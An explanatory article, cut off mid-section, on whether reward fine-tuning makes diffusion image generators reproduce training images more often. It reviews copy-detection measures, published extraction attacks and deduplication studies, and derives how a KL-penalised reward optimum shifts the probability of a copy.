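# Does reward fine-tuning make diffusion models copy their training images more often?

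## What counts as copying a training image, and what is reward fine-tuning?

A diffusion model is a neural network that generates images by gradually removing noise from a random starting pattern. Stable Diffusion, Imagen and Midjourney are well-known examples. These models learn from very large collections of captioned pictures, and most of what they produce is new, but certain prompts produce a near-exact copy of one training picture. After the initial training, developers often use reward fine-tuning, which trains the model further so that its images score well on an automatic measure of what people like.

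Reward fine-tuning may increase copying because it concentrates a model on fewer outputs. If those outputs include copies of training images, the rate of copying goes up. Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, tuned Stable Diffusion to raise an aesthetic score on 45 prompts, each the name of a common animal. The images improved at first, but later they all had high scores and looked very similar. Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation*, found that a model tuned with an early version of their method gave the same image for every prompt within two training epochs.

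However, the surviving image may not appear in any training set, and tuning can also pull a model away from what it learned in training. In *DPOK* (Fan, Watkins and colleagues, 2023), for example, Stable Diffusion tended to answer the prompt "Four roses" with whiskey-related pictures, because a whiskey brand has that name. After tuning on a reward for matching the prompt, it drew flowers. None of these three experiments compared the outputs with the training images. There seems to be no published count of copies from the same image generator before and after reward fine-tuning, so an answer has to rest largely on related evidence. How well that evidence applies depends on what counts as a copy and which images the tuning uses.

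### From noise to image

Each training step mixes a picture x with random noise ε at a chosen noise level t, giving √aₜ·x + √(1−aₜ)·ε. The factor aₜ runs from 1 (the clean picture) down to 0 (pure noise). The network predicts ε from this mixture, and training reduces the squared error across many pictures and noise levels.

Generation works in reverse, starting from pure noise. The network predicts the noise, the software removes part of it, and these steps repeat (50 times in Clark and colleagues' experiments). *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes coarse structure as forming first and fine detail later. Different starting noise normally leads to a different image, even when the prompt stays the same.

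The prompt enters as an extra input, after a text encoder has turned it into numbers. Most systems then exaggerate its influence through classifier-free guidance ("guidance" from here on). At each step the network makes two predictions, one with the prompt and one with an empty prompt, and the sampler uses

guided prediction = empty + s × (prompted − empty).

With s = 1, this is the prompted prediction. Larger values push the image further in the direction the prompt suggests. Stable Diffusion usually uses a value of about 7.5.

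*MemBench* (Hong, Oh and Sung, 2024) describes an earlier finding by Wen and colleagues that the gap between the two predictions at the first step is unusually large for prompts that lead to copies. The gap is larger for a copying prompt than for an ordinary one about 96% of the time when measured from one starting pattern, and about 99% of the time when measured from four.

### When an image is a copy

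In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023) define copying by the distance between images. Looking for exact matches works for text but could miss copied photographs, since saving a photograph in another format changes many of its pixels. Under their definition, a training image x is extractable from a model if some efficient procedure that does not receive x as an input produces an image within a distance δ of x. Distance is the root-mean-square difference between corresponding pixel values, on a scale from 0 to 1. The condition on inputs excludes the trivial case of feeding the picture in and getting it back.

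Re-encoding an image as a medium-quality JPEG puts it at a distance of about 0.02 from the original. When prompted with Ann Graham Lotz's name, Stable Diffusion reproduced a portrait of her at a distance of 0.031. Nasr and colleagues set δ at 0.15 for their main count on Stable Diffusion.

Pixel distance misses some copies and flags some images that aren't copies. Inspection by eye found 13 near-copies that the 0.15 threshold had missed. On CIFAR-10, a collection of very small pictures, even a strict threshold of 0.05 mostly flagged plain blue skies and green landscapes, which look alike even when nothing has been copied. The team therefore checked whether a generated image was abnormally close to one training image, compared with its distance to the 50 nearest.

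A second measure, SSCD (self-supervised copy detection), uses a network to reduce each image to a short list of numbers, then compares the lists instead of the pixels. Pizzi, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Self-Supervised Descriptor for Image Copy Detection*, built it for content moderation, where a platform has to recognise a banned picture after somebody has cropped it or pasted text over it. Training teaches the network to produce similar lists for altered versions of the same picture (blurred, rotated, compressed, covered with emoji, blended with another picture), while an additional training term pushes the lists of different pictures apart. The score for two images is the similarity of their lists, and higher means more alike. Pizzi and colleagues count two images as copies only if they come from the same two-dimensional source, so two photographs of one building from different angles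 are not copies.

Researchers studying diffusion models have adopted the SSCD score and added a cut-off. Hong and colleagues count a generated image as a copy if its SSCD score with at least one training image is above a threshold τ. The measured rate of copying therefore depends on τ, so a comparison of rates before and after fine-tuning would have to use the same τ.

SSCD can flag images that are not copies. *MONET* (2026), which describes how a large training set was built, used SSCD to find near-duplicates, or almost identical images, within the set. SSCD caught mirrored, heavily cropped and watermarked versions that a simpler method had missed, but it also gave false positives on pictures that share a template.

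A generated image can be an exact copy, which matches the whole training image, or a template copy, which matches it except in fixed regions whose content varies. For example, if a shop photographs every carpet in the same room from the same spot, a model may reproduce the room, the furniture and the framing but change the carpet's colour from one output to the next. Pixel distance can miss a template copy when the varying region is large. SSCD is more likely to catch it, but it sometimes matches the output to a photo of the wrong carpet.

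Neither definition counts a likeness of subject or style as copying. When Nasr and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion for a photograph of Barack Obama, it produced a clearly recognisable picture of him, but they did not count it as a copy because the four nearest training images were all at distances above 0.3. They also distinguish their work from *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?* (2022), an early study that they say dealt mainly with similarity of content, or "style copying". That study also raises the possibility of a collage of several training images, which a test against one training image at a time may miss. The distinction between likeness and copying is especially important for tuned models, because reward fine-tuning visibly changes style, and a shared style does not by itself mean that a model has copied anything. In tests by Clark and colleagues, one common reward made images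 more colourful and less photorealistic.

A model has memorized an image if some prompt can make it produce a copy, whether or not anyone uses that prompt. The copying rate is how often the model produces copies in actual use. Tuning might therefore change the copying rate even if every memorized image remains recoverable.

A memorized prompt is one that yields a copy for many or all starting patterns. Hong and colleagues mention prompts containing the word "Afghan", which led Midjourney to reproduce the famous photograph of the Afghan girl. Extraction attacks, which search for copies, therefore look for prompts that repeatedly produce nearly the same image. Nasr and colleagues generated 500 images per prompt, looked for a group of at least ten that were nearly identical, and then checked the candidates against the training set. Such repetition is a strong hint of a copy in an untuned model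 but a much weaker one in a reward-tuned model, because tuning can produce repetition by itself.

### Reward models and the ways of tuning to them

People cannot rate every image during training, so reward fine-tuning uses a reward model, a network that takes an image and its prompt and returns a number. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) built one in *ImageReward*. Annotators ranked between four and nine generated images for each prompt, which gave 136,892 comparisons over 8,878 prompts. For each pair, the network was trained to score the preferred image higher, with the loss −log σ(f(preferred) − f(rejected)), where f is the score and σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. On new prompts, the model scored the human-preferred image higher 65% of the time. Guessing would do so 50% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 71% of the time.

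Some rewards don't depend on the prompt. The LAION aesthetics predictor, for instance, was trained on 176,000 human ratings to score an image's looks from 1 to 10. Neither kind of reward involves comparing the image with the generator's training set, so neither can directly penalize a copy, though either might still happen to favour copies.

Methods of tuning to a reward fall into three families, which differ in what they train on.

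**Policy-gradient methods** train the model using its own samples and their scores. Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, treat denoising as a series of decisions, each of which picks a slightly cleaner image from a known probability distribution. Their method, DDPO, generates images, scores the finished images and adjusts the network to make the steps that led to high scores more probable. The reward can be anything computable, including the size of the image file. DPOK, from Fan and colleagues, works in much the same way. Flow-GRPO, which Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) introduced for flow-matching models (close relatives of diffusion models), generates a group of images for each prompt, then subtracts the group's mean reward from each image's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation.

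**Reward backpropagation** calculates how a small change to each pixel would alter the score, then carries that information back through the denoising steps to the generator's weights. This is possible because most reward models are themselves neural networks. The variants differ mainly in how far back they go. ReFL, from Xu and colleagues, uses a single step picked at random near the end of denoising. DRaFT, from Clark and colleagues, can go back through the whole chain but did best when it went through only the last step. AlignProp, from Prabhudesai and colleagues, picks the number of steps at random to prevent the collapse onto one image. The survey *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (2024) warns that optimizing the score this directly can lead to over-optimization, in which the score rises while the images get worse.

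**Direct preference methods**, such as Diffusion-DPO, the best known, do not use a separate reward model during tuning. They train on stored pairs of images in which a person preferred one image and rejected the other. Training shifts the generator towards the preferred image and away from the rejected one, relative to the reference model (the generator before tuning). The pairs usually come from Pick-a-Pic, whose second version has about 900,000 training pairs for some 58,000 prompts, according to *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models* (2025).

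Unlike all three, supervised fine-tuning keeps the original denoising objective and continues training on new, chosen images. Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2024) draw this contrast sharply in *Understanding Reinforcement Learning-Based Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models*. The network therefore learns from the new images as it did from its first training set, and can memorize them in the same way. In practice the distinction is less clear, because some supervised methods train the model on images it generated itself, giving more weight to those with high rewards.

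Many tuning methods also include a KL penalty, which penalizes the tuned model for differing from the reference model. A smaller penalty strength, β, allows the two models to differ more.

### Two sets of images that a tuned model could copy

A tuned generator can copy images from its original training set or from the images used in tuning. Nasr and colleagues counted 160 million images in Stable Diffusion's original training set. Testing for copies from one source gives little information about copies from the other. The last column of the table is inferred from how each method works, and none of the method papers measured it.

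| Method | Images used in tuning | Copies that could become more frequent |
|---|---|---|
| DDPO, DPOK, Flow-GRPO | The model's own new samples | Original images the model already tends to reproduce |
| DRaFT, AlignProp | The model's own new samples | Original images the model already tends to reproduce |
| ReFL | The model's own new samples, plus 625,000 web images | As above, and the web images |
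| Diffusion-DPO | Stored pairs of generated images | As above, and preferred images from the pairs |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Chosen images, real or generated | As above, and the chosen images |

Policy-gradient training never shows the network an original training picture unless the network produces one, so it can reinforce a copy only if the model generates it and it scores well against the model's other samples. DRaFT and AlignProp are similar in that they don't show the network original training pictures either. ReFL is an exception within its family. To stabilize training, Xu and colleagues alternated the reward steps with ordinary denoising on a subset of LAION-5B, a web collection of the kind that Stable Diffusion was first trained on. An increase in copying after ReFL could therefore come from renewed exposure to real pictures rather than from the reward.

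With stored pairs, the two sources can overlap. The Pick-a-Pic images came from several generators, including Stable Diffusion 2.1, Dreamlike Photoreal 2.05 and Stable Diffusion XL (*An Evaluation Framework for Product Images Background Inpainting based on Human Feedback*, 2024). If one of these generators responded to a user's prompt with a copy of a photograph from its own training set, and the user preferred it, that copy is now among the preferred images, and a different model tuned on them could learn it. We don't know whether or how often this happens, but a search limited to the tuned model's original training set could miss it.

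## How often do diffusion models copy training images before reward fine-tuning, and which ones?

Copies are uncommon before reward fine-tuning, and they come from a small part of the training set. In the best estimate for ordinary use, about 1 in 100 images that Stable Diffusion 2.1 made from real users' prompts closely matched a training image, though this count includes some false matches. The images that models copy exactly usually appear many times in the training data, often with the same caption.

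Most of the figures come from extraction attacks on models released in 2022 and 2023. The more limited evidence on newer models suggests that exact copies have become rarer but template copies persist.

### An attack on the most duplicated images

The best-known extraction attack is Nasr and colleagues' attack on Stable Diffusion 1.4. They assumed an attacker who knows some of the training captions and can request images, but cannot see the model's weights or choose its starting noise.

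They first looked for duplicates in the training set, because they expected the model to have memorized images that occur many times. Comparing the pixels of all 160 million images would have taken too much computing, so they used CLIP, a network that turns images and text into comparable lists of numbers. They reduced each image to 512 numbers and looked for images with similar lists. They then used the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated images as prompts.

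They generated 500 images for each caption, or 175 million in all, using a fast sampler that removes more noise at each step and gives slightly worse pictures. Then they searched each caption's images for groups of at least ten near-identical ones. Measuring pixel distance over the whole image produced false matches because many unrelated pictures have a grey background. They therefore cut each image into 16 square tiles and counted two images as near-identical only if the distance was small between every pair of corresponding tiles.

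Of these groups, 94 were within the distance threshold of a training image, and inspection by eye found 13 more near-copies. The paper gives the total as 109, although the two figures add up to 107. Either way, about one caption in 3,200 led to a copy, even though every caption belonged to a heavily duplicated image.

Photographs of a recognisable person made up 58% of the copies. Another 17% were mostly products for sale, 14% were logos or posters, and the rest were other art or graphics. Most of the copied images had at least 100 near-duplicates in the training set. Even 100 near-duplicates make up only about one in a million of the training images.

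Because the search started from the most duplicated images, it was very unlikely to find copies of rare ones. Nasr and colleagues therefore ran a separate test on outliers, the images whose CLIP lists were least like those of their nearest neighbours. They tried 10,000 outliers on Stable Diffusion and found no copies. On Imagen, a Google model, they tried 500 and found three copies, each of an image that occurred only once in the training set. So at least some models can copy images that aren't duplicated in their training data.

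Imagen also copied 23 of its 1,000 most duplicated images. The team concluded that Imagen memorizes more than Stable Diffusion, and pointed to its larger network, longer training and smaller dataset. The outlier test supports this conclusion, but the 23 copies are weaker evidence because the Stable Diffusion test went much further down the list of duplicated images, where copying is less likely.

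Some images also seem easier to memorize than others, whatever the model. On CIFAR-10, the collection of very small images, the team's diffusion models copied 1,280 training images, and a GAN, an older type of image generator, copied 361. The two lists shared 244 images, compared with about ten expected by chance, and the team could not explain why.

### A cheaper signal, and copies that vary

Generating 500 images for every caption is expensive. A few months later, Webster (2023), in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, described a way to pick out suspicious captions with a single denoising step. After one step, an ordinary prompt gives a blur, but a memorized prompt often gives a recognisable copy already. Webster turned this into a score for each caption c:

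score(c) = ‖σε − D(σε, c)‖²

Here σε is the starting noise and D is the model's one-step estimate of a clean image from it. A high score means the model changed the noise a lot. Computing the score takes one pass through the network, so Webster could score the captions of the 2 million most duplicated training images and keep the top 30,000.

He also devised a version for attackers who cannot inspect the model. It generates one-step images from four starting patterns, traces the edges in each and counts the edges that recur in the same place. Blurred images have few such edges. He estimates that this needs about 2,000 times less computing per caption than generating 500 full images. It is less precise, however, because plain backgrounds and textures can also score highly. He removed many of these errors by also running the earlier search for repeated outputs on only the most suspicious captions.

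Webster found that some outputs matched a training image that belonged to a different caption, so he had to search the whole training set to find these matches. Others were template copies, and he masked the varying region before measuring the distance.

| Model | Prompts tried | Exact copies | Template copies | Copies of another caption's image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1 | Full attack | 71 | 45 | 37 |
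| Stable Diffusion 2 | Full attack | 4 | 21 | 0 |
| DeepFloyd IF | 500 top-scoring prompts from Stable Diffusion 1 | 2 | 15 | 0 |
| Midjourney v4 | About 100 prompts from Stable Diffusion 1 | 2 | 8 | 5 |

The figure of 4 for Stable Diffusion 2 is uncertain, since the text of the same paper reports no exact copies from that model. The figures for DeepFloyd IF and Midjourney are minimums, because Webster tried only prompts he had already found with Stable Diffusion 1 and would have missed any image that only the other models had memorized. With Midjourney he also varied the number of denoising steps until a copy appeared, which few ordinary users would do. All the counts leave out copies with a slightly different crop or scale.

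Researchers still use the 500 candidate prompts that Webster released. Kim and No (2026), in *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings*, found that some of these prompts give a copy only from certain starting patterns and that others give badly degraded images. They kept the 86 prompts whose outputs Webster had labelled as exact copies of the caption's own image, and added 372 from MemBench that gave a copy from each of ten starting patterns. Anyone who uses Webster's list to test a reward-tuned model would need to run the reference model on it too, since a prompt that fails to give a copy after tuning may also have failed before tuning.

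### How often copies appear in ordinary use

Neither attack measures how often users get copies. Both selected training-set captions whose images were heavily duplicated, and tried each suspicious caption many times. Their totals count distinct recovered images, so a picture that appeared in ten of 500 attempts added as much as one that appeared in all 500.

*Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?* comes closer to measuring a copying rate. It took 9,000 random captions from part of Stable Diffusion's training data and generated an image from each with version 1.4. About 170 of the images, or 1.88%, had an SSCD score above 0.5 with some training image. None of them matched the image its caption came from. The search covered only 12 million images, less than 0.6% of the training data, so it must have missed some copies. But training captions can contain phrases that make the model reproduce particular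 images, so they probably lead to more copies than users' prompts do.

Most of the same researchers then tested real prompts in *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models* (Somepalli, Singla and colleagues, 2023). They took 100,000 prompts from DiffusionDB, a public record of what people had typed into Stable Diffusion, and ran them through version 2.1. They compared the results with about 400 million training images, roughly 40% of the set. About 1,200 generated images, or 1.2%, scored above 0.5.

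This is the best available figure for ordinary use, but it is rough. Some of the 1,200 were false matches between images with simple textures. But the search covered less than half of the training set, and the researchers think the true rate is higher. The threshold of 0.5 also includes images that share only an object or a background with a training image, so the figure covers more than the near-identical copies that Nasr and colleagues counted. Users could hardly have expected some of the matches. For example, a prompt for a flower made of fire produced a match to a training image whose caption was about orchids.

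Some prompts already produce the same picture from almost every starting pattern, so reward fine-tuning could reduce copying on them but has little room to increase it. Other prompts produce a copy only some of the time. In *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?*, adding "Canvas Wall Art Print" to a prompt produced one particular sofa from the training set in about 20% of images. If tuning increases copying, much of the increase would have to come from prompts like this one, which standard lists of memorized prompts tend to leave out.

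### What newer models do

The two attacks and most of the models they were tested on are more than three years old. Kim and No note that researchers have yet to examine Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX systematically for memorization, and that Stable Diffusion 1.4 remains the standard test case. One obstacle, as *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) points out, is that the older methods rely on aids such as known captions, access to the training set or large-scale filtering, and Midjourney, for instance, keeps its training data secret.

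Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MMDT*, saw no evident pixel-level copying when they gave eight image generators about 1,000 captions that mention people. The captions came from a random sample of a cleaned version of Stable Diffusion's training data, and the generators included Stable Diffusion XL, FLUX, DALL-E 3 and Amazon's Nova Canvas. The models did, however, reproduce celebrities, particular objects, the arrangement of some pictures and company watermarks.

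This is weak evidence that the newer models do not copy. Even among the most heavily duplicated images, only one caption in 3,200 led to a copy from Stable Diffusion 1.4, so a random sample of 1,000 would probably contain none. The test also missed the dozens of exact copies that Webster had already found from one of the eight generators, Openjourney, which is a further-trained version of Stable Diffusion 1.

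In *Reconstructing Template-Memorized Images from Natural Prompts*, Yarkoni, Sharif and Livni (2025) looked for template copies instead and found them in several newer models. They suspected that many come from print-on-demand shops, which use software to paste thousands of designs onto the same stock photograph of a T-shirt, a rug or a shower curtain. The training set then contains the same room or person many times, each time with a different design.

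The team collected 108 product phrases from such shops, for example "unisex t-shirt", and put short descriptions like "Galaxy" or "Floral" in front of them. They used Stable Diffusion 1.4 to generate 11,400 images, removed the design area from each one, and looked for repetition in what was left. They finished the search by eye and traced many of the sources through image search. Of the 108 phrases, 43 produced at least one template copy, and the team identified 67 templates. The prompt "blue Unisex T-Shirt" produced the face of a real person. In a survey, 70 volunteers largely agreed with the team about which images contained copied elements.

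People rarely type such phrases. Yarkoni and colleagues found them in 12,706 of 7.13 million Midjourney prompts (about 0.2%) and 818 of 1.8 million Stable Diffusion prompts (about 0.05%). They tried 35 of these prompts, and 15 produced a template copy. But they picked the shortest prompts, so the others may well produce copies less often.

The same phrases still produced some template copies in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, Flux-Schnell and Midjourney v6.1, though fewer than in the older models. The team shows examples but gives no counts. Stable Diffusion 3.5 sometimes reproduced only a trace of the source photograph, such as a person's pose. Because the phrases came from work on Stable Diffusion 1.4, the test would have missed templates that only the newer models had memorized.

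Old and new models differ in training data, network design and text encoder. Any of these could explain the difference in copying between them, so we can't infer anything about reward fine-tuning from it.

### How much duplication there was, and what removing it achieved

The heavy duplication came from how the training data was collected. Stable Diffusion was trained on LAION-2B, about two billion captioned images that automated programs had gathered from the web. Webster, Simon and colleagues (2023) reported in *On the De-duplication of LAION-2B*, two months before Webster's attack, that roughly 700 million of these images, about a third, were near-duplicates. They had searched compressed CLIP lists, and checks against the uncompressed ones suggested that about nine in ten of the flagged images were real duplicates, though the method also missed some. In his later paper, Webster added that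 around 500 million images were byte-for-byte duplicates.

The captions repeat even more. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023), a study of several large training sets, counts 1.25 billion duplicate captions in the English part of LAION, or 54% of the total.

Copied images tend to occur more often in the training data than other images. In *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?*, a random training image occurred 11.6 times on average, while training images that Stable Diffusion's outputs matched with an SSCD score above 0.5 occurred 34.1 times. But many heavily duplicated images are not copied. Webster and colleagues generated nine images for each of 100 of the most duplicated pictures. They found several exact copies, including a photograph of Sylvester Stallone that appeared regardless of the starting noise, but other pictures were copied only loosely or not at all.

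Copied images often appear in the training data more than once with the same caption. Webster found that the duplicates of exactly copied images had the same caption much more often than the duplicates of other images did. Somepalli and colleagues found about 50 groups of at least 250 near-identical images each, and prompted Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 40 captions from each group. The model made close copies only for groups whose captions were also alike.

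The developers of Stable Diffusion 2 removed duplicates before training by using a perceptual hash, a short fingerprint that changes little when somebody resizes or resaves a picture. In Webster's count, exact copies fell from 71 to at most 4, but template copies only fell from 45 to 21. Webster's explanation is that two photographs of the same room with different carpets do not count as duplicates in the usual sense. Each full picture occurs only a few times, while the part outside the carpet occurs very often. The 1.2% rate for users' prompts also comes from a model in this deduplicated series, so removing duplicates did not end copying.

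Deduplication may not have caused the whole drop in exact copies, because Stable Diffusion 2 also had a new text encoder. Nasr and colleagues tested deduplication by itself, but on CIFAR-10. They removed 5,275 of the 50,000 images and trained a new model, which copied 986 training images instead of 1,280. They expect a larger effect on web-scale data, where they saw a closer link between duplication and copying.

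### Why a model memorizes some images and not others

The training objective itself favours copying. Shah, Kalavasis and colleagues (2026), in *Does Generation Require Memorization?*, set out a result from earlier work: a network that minimized the denoising loss perfectly on a finite training set could produce nothing except training images. Given a noisy mixture z at noise level t, its best guess at the clean picture would be a weighted average of all the training images x₁ to xₙ, with weights

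wᵢ ∝ exp(−‖z − √aₜ·xᵢ‖² / (2(1 − aₜ))).

Images closer to z get more weight. As the noise falls, 1 − aₜ approaches zero and the nearest image gets almost all the weight, so generation ends on that image.

In the formula, an image that occurs 100 times enters the average 100 times, so its pull is 100 times stronger. Only its share of the data matters, though, so if every image occurred 1,000 times, the extra factor would cancel out. *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?* makes the same point about training, that duplicating the whole dataset should change nothing if the number of updates stays the same.

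An ideal model that takes a prompt averages only over the training images whose caption matches the prompt. If only one image has that caption, the model would return that image from any starting noise, as happens with a memorized prompt.

#### Training time

Real networks produce new images because they never reach this perfect solution, and how close they get depends partly on how long they train. For *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) trained small models on sets of 128 to 32,768 greyscale faces. They counted an output as a copy if its nearest training image was less than a third as far away as the second nearest.

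Image quality levelled off after about 100,000 training steps, regardless of dataset size. Copying began later, after about 300 steps for each image in the dataset, so a model trained on 1,000 images would start copying after roughly 300,000 steps. Larger networks began to copy sooner.

A small dataset makes copying more likely even without duplicates, and not just because the model sees each picture more often. Bonnaire and colleagues tested this by using every image at every step, so that all the models had seen each picture equally often, and larger datasets still delayed copying by the same proportion. *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?* similarly found that models trained on 300 or 3,000 celebrity faces made obvious copies, while one trained on the full collection did not. Nobody has shown that the rule of 300 steps per image holds for large models with text prompts.

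Among the CIFAR-10 generators that Nasr and colleagues compared, those with better FID scores generally copied more. FID compares the statistics of generated images with those of real ones, so a model can improve its score by reproducing its training data more faithfully. The pattern may not carry over to reward fine-tuning, because a reward model measures something else.

#### Captions that work like keys

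To test how captions affect copying, Somepalli and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 2.1 further on a small set of images from ten classes, varying the captions each time. Copying was lowest when every image had the caption "An image" and highest when each image had its own machine-written description. Captions of six random words, unique to each image but unrelated to it, led to less copying than the descriptions. The researchers compare specific captions to keys that retrieve particular images from the model's memory.

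They then repeated some images several times in the training data. More repetition increased copying when every repeat had the same caption, but reduced it when the captions differed. The higher risk of copying for duplicate images with duplicate captions fits the evidence on Stable Diffusion 1 from Webster and from the 50 groups of near-identical images.

#### An accident of padding

Kim and No attribute much of the exact copying in Stable Diffusion 1.4 to how it handles short prompts. Its CLIP text encoder always processes 77 positions and fills the unused ones by repeating the marker that ends the text. CLIP's training concentrates the meaning of the whole sentence in that marker, so the image generator receives dozens of near-identical summaries of a short prompt. All the memorized prompts that Kim and No examined were under 40 positions long.

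They tested this by blanking out parts of the encoded prompt and comparing the new image with the original. When they blanked out the words of the prompt, the image kept most of its structure, with an SSCD score of 0.42. Blanking out only the end marker changed almost nothing (0.95), while blanking out the padding gave an entirely different image (0.07). Replacing the padding with exclamation marks prevented most copying, lowering the score to 0.14, and the images still matched the prompt just as well.

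Stable Diffusion 2.1 pads prompts with a neutral filler, and Kim and No believe that this, rather than deduplication, is why it makes almost no exact copies. Their experiments show that padding strongly affects copying in version 1.4, but they don't rule out an effect from deduplication, because the developers made both changes in the same release. Separating the two effects would require a model trained with only one of the changes.

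Padding does not seem to explain template copies. In *You Don't Need All That Attention*, Zhao, Triantafillou and Triantafillou (2026) measured how strongly the image generator draws on each position of the prompt. For exact copies from Stable Diffusion 1.4, the end marker and some of the words stood out. For template copies from Stable Diffusion 2.0, the end marker did not stand out, and the positions that did varied from prompt to prompt.

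#### Guidance

Whether a memorized image appears also depends on when guidance is applied. In *Classifier-Free Guidance inside the Attraction Basin May Cause Memorization*, Jain, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) started generation without guidance and switched it on at different points. For memorized prompts, the gap between the model's predictions with and without the prompt stayed large for a while, then dropped sharply. Switching guidance on before the drop produced the memorized image, while switching it on afterwards produced a new image that still fitted the prompt.

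Delaying guidance can stop the copying abruptly. In one example, with noise levels numbered from 1,000 down to 0, switching guidance on at 779 produced the copy, but switching it on one step later, at 759, did not. Jain and colleagues describe the early stage as an attraction basin, a region where guidance pulls the image towards the memorized one almost regardless of where it started. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the point at which the image escaped the basin varied with the prompt and the starting noise. When guidance was switched on too late, the image ignored much of the prompt.

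The same weights can therefore produce a copy or a new image depending on the sampler's settings. A fair comparison of copying before and after reward fine-tuning would have to use the same guidance strength and schedule, because a change in either could look like an effect of the reward.

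## What does optimizing a reward do to the probability of a copy?

Reward fine-tuning makes a copy more likely if the copy scores well enough against the other images the model could produce for the same prompt, and less likely otherwise. The score it needs rises with the strength of the optimization, from a little above average when optimization is weak to usually near the top when it is strong.

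These conclusions come from a formula for the ideal result of tuning with a KL penalty. The formula is standard mathematics, but its implications for copying are inferences, because there seems to be no published test of it against counts of copies. Real training also differs from this ideal in several ways.

### The ideal tuned model

For a prompt c, let p_ref(x|c) be the probability that the reference model produces image x, and let r(x,c) be the reward of that image. Tuning with a KL penalty looks for the distribution p that maximizes

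average reward under p − β × KL(p ‖ p_ref).

The KL term is the average of log(p(x|c) / p_ref(x|c)) over the images the tuned model produces. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as they diverge.

Uehara and colleagues give the solution for diffusion models, and *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives it in a few lines. The probabilities must add up to 1, so the derivation introduces a constant λ to enforce this. It then sets the derivative with respect to each p(x|c) to zero:

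r(x,c) − β × (log(p(x|c) / p_ref(x|c)) + 1) + λ = 0.

Solving for p gives

p_tuned(x|c) = p_ref(x|c) × exp(r(x,c)/β) / Z(c).

Z(c) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. It equals the reference model's average of exp(r/β) for that prompt.

Tuning therefore multiplies a copy's probability by exp(r_copy/β) / Z(c), so the copy becomes more common if exp(r_copy/β) is larger than Z(c). Because the exponential gives extra weight to high rewards, a copy with the average reward becomes rarer whenever rewards vary, and a copy with a slightly above-average reward can too.

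The normalizing constant Z(c) is the same for every image of a prompt, so it cancels when we compare two images. Zhu, Wang and colleagues built a training method on this cancellation (*Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation*, 2026). The ratio of a copy's probability to a new image's probability changes by a factor of exp((r_copy − r_new)/β), which depends on the rewards only through their difference, so a prompt whose images all score highly is no more likely to gain copies than one whose images all score badly.

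A copy is any image close enough to the training image to count as one, so the probability of a copy is the sum of the probabilities of many slightly different images. These images look nearly the same, so the examples below use one reward for all of them.

### Example 1: all new images score alike

As a hypothetical example, suppose the reference model produces a copy 5% of the time for some prompt, every new image has the same reward, and the copy's reward minus that of a new image is Δ. Tuning then multiplies the odds of a copy by exp(Δ/β). If Δ/β = 2, the odds rise by a factor of 7.4, and the probability of a copy goes from 5% to 28%. If Δ/β = −2, the probability falls to 0.7%.

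The same calculation for other starting points gives:

| Share of copies before tuning | After tuning, Δ/β = −2 | After tuning, Δ/β = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.7% |
| 5% | 0.7% | 28% |
| 20% | 3% | 65% |
| 95% | 72% | 99% |

The probability of a copy increases by the most percentage points for prompts that already produce one some of the time, like the "Canvas Wall Art Print" prompts. When a prompt rarely produces a copy, copies can become several times more common and still be rare.

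If a copy's share falls, an extraction attack can also miss it. The attack in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* needed at least ten near-identical images out of 500. A copy with a 5% share would appear about 25 times in 500 images, but one with a 0.7% share would appear only three or four times, so the attack would probably miss it even though the model could still produce it. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves, for a finite set of possible outputs, that the ideal model keeps a nonzero probability for everything the reference model can produce, as long as β is above zero. In the ideal case, then, tuning with a penalty can make a copy very rare but not impossible.

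### Example 2: new images vary in quality

Usually some new images score much better than others. As a second illustration, suppose the rewards of new images follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and the copy is rare and has reward Δ. The average of exp(r/β) is then approximately exp(σ²/(2β²)), so tuning multiplies the copy's probability by about

exp(Δ/β − σ²/(2β²)).

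The copy's share rises only if Δ is greater than σ²/(2β). With σ = 1, Δ must be above 1 when β = 0.5, and above 2 when β = 0.25. The table shows the multiplier for three copies at three penalty strengths.

| Copy's reward (σ = 1) | New images that score higher | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 1.6 | 1 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 4.5 | 7.4 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.1% | 12 | 55 | 55 |

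As the penalty weakens, a copy with a reward of 2 first becomes more common, then less common, because tuning also favours the new images with the highest rewards. The average reward of new images after tuning is σ²/β, which rises as β falls, while the copy's reward stays at 2. The copy's share grows while its reward is above the tuned model's average, and peaks at β = 0.5, when that average reaches 2. At β = 0.25 the share is back to its value before tuning, and at β = 0.2 it is less than a tenth of that value.

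More optimization therefore does not always increase copying. If actual training follows a similar path, a model could copy more than its reference model halfway through tuning and less by the end.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, work out what happens as β approaches zero. If one image has a higher reward than anything else the reference model can produce, the ideal tuned model eventually produces only that image. The probability of a copy for that prompt therefore rises to one if the image is a copy and falls to zero if it is new. Variety is lost equally in both cases, so whether copying increases depends on whether copies score near the top.

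### Where real training departs from the formula

#### Rewards with a maximum

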